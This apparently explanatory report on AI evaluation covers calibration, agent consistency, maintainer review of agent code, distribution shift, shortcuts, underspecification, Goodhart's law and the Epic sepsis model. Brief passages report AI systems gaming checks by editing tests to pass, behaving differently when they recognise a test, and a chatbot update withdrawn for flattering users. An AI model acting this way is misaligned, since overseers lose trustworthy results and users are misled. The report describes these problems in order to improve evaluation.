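This complicates the idea that more metrics make an evaluation more complete. A court that looks only at accuracy has little to decide, because 64% and 67% are nearly the same. Once it looks at the other three rates, it has to decide which matters most, because it cannot equalise all of them. If the court thinks that the worst injustice is to detain people who would have done no harm, it might set a higher threshold for Black defendants to equalise the false positive rates. Defendants with the same score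 would then be treated differently depending on their race, which many people consider unjust and which may be illegal. The identity shows that the court has to choose, but the court can't use it to decide which option is better.

ProPublica's figures need some caution because its data record new charges, which are not the same as new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the base rate for Black defendants is too high, and the other rates are distorted as well. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein also found that the journalists had mistakenly kept some reoffenders whom they should have dropped for lack of two full years of records. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake affects the predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and miss rates on which ProPublica based its argument.

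### Calibration

Many models state a confidence with each answer, and people use it to decide which answers to check. For a *calibrated* model,

P(right | confidence = c) = c, for every c.

When a calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Turri and colleagues note that confidence scores often go unverified, although accuracy is fairly easy to verify when the true labels are clear.

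The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Testers sort N answers into bins by confidence, for example one bin for 90% to 100% and another for 80% to 90%. In bin b, let n_b be the number of answers, c̄_b their average confidence and ȳ_b the share that were right. Then

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

which is the average gap between confidence and success, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose three models each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. Each states one confidence for half of its answers and one for the other half.

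| Model | One half of the answers | The other half | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Informative** | 95% confident, 95% right | 65% confident, 65% right | 0 | 0.138 |
| **Overconfident** | 99% confident, 90% right | 90% confident, 70% right | 0.145 | 0.174 |
| **Uniform** | 80% confident, 80% right | 80% confident, 80% right | 0 | 0.160 |

For the overconfident model, the calculation is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.145. Someone who trusts this model's 500 most confident answers without checking them will expect about 5 mistakes but get 50.

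The uniform model has a perfect ECE, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. It lacks *discrimination*, meaning that its right answers do not get higher confidence than its wrong ones. Testers can measure discrimination with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, and lower is better. ECE also depends on how testers draw the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin.

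Much of the modern work on calibration goes back to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which Turri and colleagues cite. Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of the time were more accurate than those of the 1990s but worse calibrated, and usually overconfident. They proposed a simple correction called temperature scaling, in which developers divide the network's raw scores by a single positive number before converting them to probabilities. They choose that number using data kept out of training. The division doesn't change which score is highest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same. On one image classifier with 110 layers, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from about 17% to about 1%, an improvement that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

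Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than earlier ones, and Anthropic's Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. An agent doing work like GAIA's may therefore give a good estimate of how often it succeeds overall and still be poor at picking out the tasks it got wrong.

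Errors in a test can also make a model look badly calibrated. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26 for their main results. When they compared the two sets, calibration was better on the clean one. An agent that solves a task and states high confidence appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

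### Consistency

Many agents can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next. Suppose a company tests two agents on 100 customer-service tasks. The first agent always succeeds on 90 of them and always fails on the other 10. The second has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. If the company runs each task once, both agents will score about 90%.

The company then picks a task at random and has each agent try it eight times. The steady agent has a 0.90 chance of succeeding all eight times, since that depends only on whether the task is one of the 90 it solves. The erratic agent has a chance of 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

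Researchers write the chance of succeeding on all k tries as pass^k, and the chance of succeeding on at least one of them as pass@k. Both are 0.90 for the steady agent, for any k. The erratic agent's pass@8 is almost exactly 1, but its pass^8 is much lower than the steady agent's. Which agent is better depends on the work. If mistakes are easy to detect and tasks are easy to retry, the erratic agent is better because it will eventually get every task right. If nobody checks the results, the steady agent is safer, because the company can find out which 10 tasks it fails and give them to staff. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to somebody who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it works alone.

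They measure consistency by running each of T tasks several times and recording the share of successes on task t, written p̂_t:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With many runs, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

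A sufficiently accurate agent will also be largely consistent. If accuracy is a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. But a long series of tasks is still a problem, because an agent with a 99% chance of success on each task has only a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the random choice of words, so any variation came from sources such as small rounding differences. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of solving a task and don't always use the same one. The agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

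Outcome consistency is one of the paper's twelve metrics, which cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Most agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail at random, yet many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The overall score, which leaves out safety, rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, that they ran each with only one software set-up, and that other ways of weighting the metrics would be reasonable. The τ-bench results are also fairly imprecise because they come from only 26 tasks.

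Larger sets of questions show the same sensitivity to wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that when researchers paraphrased benchmark questions, models gave differing answers to about 15% to 30% of them. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares 21 models' ordinary benchmark scores with their results on several wordings of each question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the median accuracy was 93.8%. The median share of problems a model solved under every wording was 77.8%, and the median share it solved under at least one was 97.8%. The original wording did not systematically help or hurt the models. An accuracy of 93.8% may therefore be a fair estimate of average success, but it is a poor guide to how many problems a model will solve regardless of wording.

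The models in these studies are no longer the newest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models from leading companies, some newer and some older, on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The 544 questions come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers compared how often a model was right on a single try with how often it was right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

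The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every question family. When they had to be right consistently, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the top figure to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with those questions than with text and symbols.

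Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that cause trouble, so they kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to people. These percentages therefore do not show how often models fail at easy questions in general. The gap between the two ways of scoring is more informative than either score alone, because both scores cover the same models and questions. A buyer who saw only the single-try results might think there were almost no questions left that the best models could get wrong.

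### Usable work

An answer can pass a test and still be no good to the person who asked for it. The best evidence of this comes from open-source software, where people outside a project can propose changes to its code. The project's maintainers review each proposal, called a pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the project's main code. Automated tests check whether the program behaves correctly in particular cases, but maintainers also want readable code, documentation, and a style that matches the rest of the project.

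If maintainers never accept a change that fails the tests, the share of an agent's work that they can use is

P(accepted) = P(passes tests) × P(accepted | passes tests).

A benchmark that relies on automated tests measures how often an agent's changes pass those tests, but not how often maintainers would accept the passing changes. Two agents might each pass the tests on 60% of tasks. If maintainers would accept 90% of one agent's passing changes and 50% of the other's, the agents would produce usable changes on 54% and 30% of tasks.

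METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review. In one comparison, reported in *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large projects. It passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none that a maintainer could have merged as is.

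Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. One did not do its main job properly, although the tests had not detected this. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed, whereas the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. So the agent's work had some value, perhaps a good deal, but was unfinished. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and four passing changes are too few to support a precise estimate.

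METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The AI models' changes were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software problems, and 265 of them had passed its tests.

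The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. To account for this variation in maintainers' judgments, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its work accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points lower than the rate at which models passed the tests, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed.

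Some changes were rejected for poor style, but others were rejected because they broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem. In the same study, Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of 95 tasks and GPT-5 passed on 61, but METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in code quality.

Some of the gap may come from the test conditions rather than the models. They had one attempt each, while a human developer normally gets comments from the maintainers and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and says its results do not establish a basic limit on what the models can do. The reviews were also artificial because the maintainers were looking at old problems without their usual automated checks. However, METR made the comparison more generous to the models by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the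 one fault that every passing change had in the earlier study.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one specific change, and such tests can reject a different solution that works just as well. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed some of the failed changes, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected acceptable work.

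The newest model that METR's maintainers reviewed was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may well produce more acceptable code. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined whether a higher-scoring model made a difference in everyday use. In June 2026, a US government order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on a related benchmark. Hua followed 297 developers through the change and compared them with developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed changes merged within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

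The better model may have made a difference that the merge rate didn't show. More than 90% of proposals were already being merged before the developers got access to Fable 5, so the rate had little room to rise. It also wouldn't reflect a better model's ability to handle larger or harder tasks, because every merged change counts as one. Hua checked a sample of 2,019 proposals and found that in 95% of cases the author had merged the change themselves, so the study provides little evidence about whether an independent reviewer would have preferred the higher-scoring model's work.

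METR has since tested models on tasks that are harder to score automatically, as reported in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same models continued to improve quickly on tasks that a computer can check.

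## Why a high test score may not carry over to use

A system can get good results for error costs, differences between groups, calibration and consistency and still do badly in use, because all of these are measured on test data. The data may change after testing. The model may rely on a clue that works only in data like the test data. The training procedure may not settle how the model behaves on other kinds of data, so that behaviour depends on chance. Or somebody may have raised the score without improving what it was supposed to measure.

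### Distribution shift

Turri and colleagues imagine a streaming service for old songs, where users make requests by voice. The developers train and test the speech recogniser on middle-aged and older speakers, who are the intended customers. It works well for six months, but then teenagers start to join and average accuracy falls.

The example has no figures, but suppose the recogniser gets 95% of requests right for older users and 70% for teenagers. If teenagers make a share w of the requests, then

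Accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − w) + 0.70 × w.

Overall accuracy is 93.75% when teenagers make 5% of the requests and 85% when they make 40%, even though the model and its accuracy for each group stay the same. If the service needs 90% accuracy overall, the model falls short once teenagers make more than a fifth of the requests.

This is a change in the inputs. A distribution of inputs x and right answers y has two factors,

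P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x).

P(x) describes which inputs arrive, and P(y | x) describes which answers are right for a given input. A change in P(x) is *covariate shift*, or *data drift* when it develops over time. A change in P(y | x) is *concept drift*. For example, suppose a user says "play the weekend". Twenty-five years ago, the right transcription was "the weekend". Now the same sounds are probably a request for music by the singer The Weeknd, so the right transcription has changed.

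The two kinds of change differ in whether the old test data are still useful. If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old labels are still correct, and the developers can estimate the new error by giving more weight to the kinds of example that have become more common:

R_new(f) = E_old[ (P_new(x) / P_old(x)) × ℓ(f(x), y) ].

The calculation for the streaming service is an example of this with two groups. It works only if the old test data include some teenagers, and the developers in the example tested none. Even with 50 teenage recordings, the 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With concept drift, some of the old labels are wrong and weighting can't correct them, so somebody has to label new data. Monitoring can reveal both kinds of drift, but only once the released system is already handling the changed data.

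A shift can also exist from the first day of use because the developers tested the system in one place and installed it in another. For example, researchers test models on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras that supplied none of the training data. The animals may be the same, but the angle, lighting and background are different.

### Shortcuts

The speech recogniser did badly with teenagers because it had not learned from speech like theirs. A model can also do well on a test for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its best-known example is a classifier that appears to recognise cows but is largely recognising grass, so it fails when the cow is on a beach.

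An ordinary test can miss a model's reliance on the background. Suppose a test set has 500 photographs with cows and 500 without, and grass appears in 98% of the cow photographs and 2% of the others. A model that answers "cow" whenever it detects grass is 98% accurate. Its 20 mistakes are the 10 photographs of cows without grass and the 10 of grass without cows, but the developer sees only a 2% error rate. A model that recognises the shape of a cow and makes 20 mistakes unrelated to grass gets the same score. Doubling the test set would not help, because the new photographs would contain grass in the same proportions. The developer needs a different test, with cows indoors and empty meadows, where the first model would get almost everything wrong.

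Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The researchers intended it to use shape, but nothing in the training data indicated this, and the network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers put the shapes elsewhere.

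In a more worrying example they cite, a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well at several hospitals but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had much more of it than others. Suppose half the scans come from a hospital where 30% show pneumonia and half from one where 1% do. A model that uses only the token, and gives every scan from the first hospital the higher score, has an AUC of about 0.78 on the combined data. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

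Whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends partly on what the system is for. Grass is real evidence that an animal is a cow, and people use background too, although Geirhos and colleagues note that people are affected much less when it is missing. In an app that sorts photographs from one dairy farm, the grass rule might never cause trouble. It becomes a problem when the system is used on data in which grass and cows no longer go together, so the harm requires both a shortcut and a shift in the data. The same shift would barely affect a model that recognised cows by their shape. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reliably fix the problem, because very large datasets also contain shortcuts.

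### Underspecification

A developer who knows that a model relies on grass to recognize cows can photograph cows on beaches. It is harder to guard against differences between models that nobody has thought to look for.

Training usually starts from random internal values and takes the examples in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so two runs with different seeds produce different models. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers tend to treat these models as interchangeable. To test whether they are, D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly with little more than the seed changed, confirmed that the held-out scores were about equal,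 and then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover.

The models diverged in every field the researchers tried. Image classifiers that agreed on ordinary photographs differed on corrupted ones and on household objects in unusual positions. Models that detected eye disease from retinal photographs differed on images from a type of camera not in the training data. Models for skin conditions differed in how well they performed on different skin types. Language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another differed on examples where superficial clues, such as shared words, pointed to the wrong answer. Models that predicted kidney injury from hospital records differed in how much they depended on the timing of measurements, which reflects ward routines as well as the patient's condition.

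This problem is separate from shortcuts, although the two often occur together. If every run learns the grass rule, all the models fail on the beach because of the training data. If some runs learn grass and others learn shape, whether the company gets a good model depends on luck, and it cannot tell from the held-out score which kind it has.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained one image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 94.42%, but some runs got above 95%, which looks like a real improvement. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second, so nearly all of their lead was luck with particular images. Jordan estimated that the runs' accuracies on the underlying distribution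 had a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points.

The runs did differ on shifted data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the original distribution and 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same kinds of object. Among 50 such classifiers, two will typically differ by more than a point in accuracy on the sketches. This supports D'Amour and colleagues, since the models had nearly equal accuracy on the kind of data developers normally test on and less equal accuracy on the sketches. It also suggests that the effect can be small, and a company that lost one point of accuracy through an unlucky seed might never notice.

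The differences can also be very large. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models to detect tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on held-out slides from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 95%. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and this affected some models far more than others. The seed was not the only cause, because the models had different designs and the variation remained when the researchers averaged ten runs of each. A hospital choosing among these models by held-out score could not have identified the ones that would perform worst on its own slides.

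A stress test therefore applies to one particular trained model, and developers who retrain with a new seed have to repeat it. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, in medical imaging, variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) points out that studies of seeds in language models usually compare scores over a whole test set and overlook individual items. In Jordan's experiment, 36% of the runs classified one test image correctly and the rest got it wrong, although their overall accuracies were practically the same. Two equally accurate diagnostic models could likewise misdiagnose different patients.

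### When the score becomes the target

Other problems arise because people want the test score to go up, whereas those described so far can arise even if everyone treats it purely as information. This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Hutchinson and colleagues quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argue in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) that AI is especially prone to this, because most current methods work by optimising a metric. Building on their argument, Turri and colleagues warn that optimising an inadequate metric too hard can lead to manipulation, gaming and a focus on the short term. Their example is Facebook, which wanted to help people connect. It could not measure connection directly, so it measured the time people spent on the platform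 and the number of posts they interacted with. According to Turri and colleagues, the algorithm learned to show people posts that upset or angered them, which may have increased engagement but hindered progress towards helping people connect.

Time on the platform was a reasonable metric to choose. Before anybody optimised it, it may well have been a fair sign of connection, because people stayed longer when their friends had posted more. But that relationship held for the feeds people already had. An algorithm that searches for whatever keeps people longest will find other kinds of feed, including ones full of arguments between strangers, where more time doesn't mean more connection. Chatbot developers have had a similar problem. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too eager to please its users.

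How often does pursuing a score spoil it? Less often than the law implies, judging by image classification. Researchers competed on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets for about a decade and adjusted their models to do well on them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, whose newly collected test sets produced much lower scores, examines whether this competition was to blame. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, let D and D′ be the distributions behind them, and let L be the error. Then

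L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test set, the second is the effect of any difference between the distributions, and the third is sampling error, which was too small to account for the drop. Later models lost less accuracy than older ones. If tuning were responsible, they should have lost the most, because they had benefited from more of it. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and they could recover almost the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest candidates.

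So a decade of competition had made the models better at classifying photographs, as well as better at the test. One likely reason is that a classifier has few ways to raise its score without getting better at classifying photographs. An AI agent has more options. If a developer asks it to make a program pass its tests, it can get a perfect score by repairing the program or by editing the tests.

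An agent's success rate means little unless somebody has checked how the agent succeeded. Recent models also often recognise that they are being tested, and they may behave differently when they believe the task is real, so test results are weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### The Epic sepsis model

Several of these problems affected a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals installed. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, which sells medical records software, built the model into that software to warn staff which patients were at risk. The model repeatedly recalculates a patient's risk score during their stay, and hospitals can have it send an alert when the score is high.

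Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They used the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The researchers excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened, because an alert is of little use once treatment has begun, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's fact sheet.

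*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, gives the other main results, a sensitivity (recall) of 33% and a predictive value of 12%. For every 100 patients who developed sepsis, the model missed 67. It raised about 275 alerts to find the other 33, and about 242 of those alerts were false. Wong and colleagues also checked how much the model added to what doctors already did. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time.

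Epic's higher figures came from a different definition of sepsis, based on the billing codes that hospitals enter for insurers. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a study co-author's comments that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise definition and not the one that matters to patients or health systems. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point, but a warning has to come before the doctors know. The two sides agreed on the arithmetic but disagreed about the label, meaning what the model should have been predicting and when, so more test data would not have settled the dispute.

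Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second Michigan study, which looked more closely at the timing of the model's predictions for 77,000 adults. The model appeared accurate when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatments for sepsis. By then, clinicians already suspected it. A blood test ordered because of that suspicion is strong evidence that a patient may have sepsis, but a model that relies on it adds little to what the doctor already suspects.

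Results also varied between evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Differences between hospitals and differences in method probably each explain part of that range. For instance, many researchers judge the model by each patient's highest score during the whole stay, which may come too late to be useful.

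Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used one fixed formula everywhere, whereas each hospital trains the second on its own patients. The new version also learns from a clinical definition of sepsis. These changes address the shift between hospitals and the complaint about billing codes, and the results are better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92.

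The same study found considerable variation between institutions, low predictive values and a heavy burden of alerts. When a condition is rare, a model can have a high AUC even if most of its alerts are false. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, and a model flags 80% of them and 15% of the other patients, only 22% of its alerts are correct. The study recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients before relying on it. TechTarget reports that researchers at Northwell Health combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, and found that none of the tools had an average AUC above 0.79.

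### When rankings survive a shift

A serious objection is that a held-out score does carry over to use, at least for choosing between models. The ranking of ImageNet models held up on a second test set, and rankings often hold up under larger shifts in the data too.

The strongest evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data and on shifted data, and plotted one against the other. In many cases the points lay almost exactly on a line,

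Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b,

where a and b are constants for a given pair of datasets. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. The table gives R², which is 1 when every point is on the line and 0 when the line explains none of the variation.

| Shifted data | Models | R² |
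|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 images, collected like the originals | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| New ImageNet images, collected like the originals | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Longer training, more data of the same kind and different settings moved a model along the same line relating held-out accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data. This helps developers, because ordinary gains in held-out accuracy came with gains on the shifted data too.

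Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They model each class as a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the shift as a push on the clouds in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one a given classifier uses to separate the classes, so the push hardly affects any of the classifiers. If the shift also brings the clouds closer together or widens each one, it lowers all the accuracies in a regular way.

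The explanation also suggests when the line should break down. It requires the shift to be unrelated to what the models have learned, which isn't true when a model that looks for grass is moved from meadows to beaches. It also requires the shape of the clouds to stay the same. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changes that shape, and R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. There was also no clear line in a realistic medical case, tissue slides from a new hospital.

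Models that do better on held-out data can even do worse on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the right label. With correct labels, models that were more accurate on held-out data were also more accurate on shifted data. The researchers then corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained models until they fitted every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Among these models, those with higher held-out accuracy did worse on the shifted data.

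To fit a wrong label, a model has to use some irrelevant detail of the image, because the relevant details indicate the right answer. Many small dependences of this kind may do little harm on familiar data, but a shift can push the irrelevant details in the same direction at once, and then the errors add up. For a simple linear model, Sanyal and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the chance that a shift turns a correct answer into a wrong one is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the model uses. In their simulations, more training data with noisy labels raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift. Few real datasets have labels as bad as those in the satellite experiment, and models that stopped training before fitting all the errors still showed a weaker positive relationship between the two accuracies. Still, the relationship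 can fail in a predictable way, so developers with noisy labels have a reason to check whether it holds for their models.

Where the line does hold, it helps a buyer choose between models, but as with the car maker's detectors, the best one may still not be good enough. The best CIFAR-10 classifier came first on both the old and the new test set, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. A company that had planned for 16 mistakes per thousand images would have had 45. On ImageNet, a buyer who required 80% accuracy would have accepted the leading model on its original score of 82.9% and rejected it on its new score of 72.2%. Researchers had collected the new images to be as similar as possible to the originals.

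If the buyer knew the line, they could predict the lower figure, but a and b differ from one shift to another. To estimate them for a new hospital, someone has to collect and label slides there and run several models on them. With those slides, the hospital can just test the model it plans to use.

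## How testing is separated from the rest of development

Testing a tumour detector on a new hospital's slides requires someone to supply the slides, someone to run the model, and someone who knows what the hospital wants the detector for. These are often different people in different organisations. Turri and colleagues use "siloed" to describe several such divisions in testing, which have different causes and remedies.

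### Time, people and information

Testing is separated *in time* when a team treats it as a single phase with a beginning and an end. Turri and colleagues note that descriptions of the lifecycle often present testing this way, or as part of training. They think many teams avoid frequent testing because it seems too slow, when the slow part is fixing errors, especially those found late.

Testing is separated *by personnel* when one group builds a system and another tests it. The testers may be another team, a quality assurance department or a contractor.

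Testing is separated *in information* when testers or developers lack knowledge that they need and the other group has. Testers may not know where the training data came from or how people collected and labelled it. According to Turri and colleagues, this makes it hard to detect bias or decide which unusual cases to test. Developers may not know what the finished system has to do.

Testing can be separated from the rest of development in time, people or information, and each kind of separation can occur without the others. A lone developer who knows everything about her spam filter but tests it only once, before release, has separated testing only in time. If a bank has a dedicated test team that sees all the data and design documents and tests a new version every week, only the people are separate. A single team that builds and tests its model together every day still lacks information if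 its training data comes from a supplier that won't explain how it chose the labels.

Putting everyone in one team doesn't guarantee that they share what they know. Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, describe an eight-person team building a health product for a government client. Its only data scientist felt somewhat isolated from the rest. The researchers found data scientists working alone in every kind of organisation they studied, including small teams like this one.

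### How every stage can pass while the system fails

A system can fail even if each group tests its own stage properly and every stage passes. Each group tests against a specification of what its piece of the system must do, but the whole system also depends on assumptions that appear in no specification. If one of those assumptions is false, no stage's tests will detect it.

Let S₁ to Sₙ stand for "stage 1 meets its specification" and so on, let A be the unwritten assumption, and let R be what the users need. Then

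(S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ∧ A) ⇒ R, but (S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ) ⇏ R.

Suppose a bottling plant wants to remove badly sealed bottles. A camera photographs 20 bottles a second, and an arm two seconds further down the line pushes the bad ones off. The model team has to find at least 95% of the bad seals in a set of stored photographs, and its model finds 98%. The software engineers have to deliver 20 photographs a second and move the arm whenever the answer is "bad". The model isn't ready yet, so they test with a stand-in program that answers instantly, and everything works. Operations staff check that the plant's computer can run for a week without crashing, and it does.

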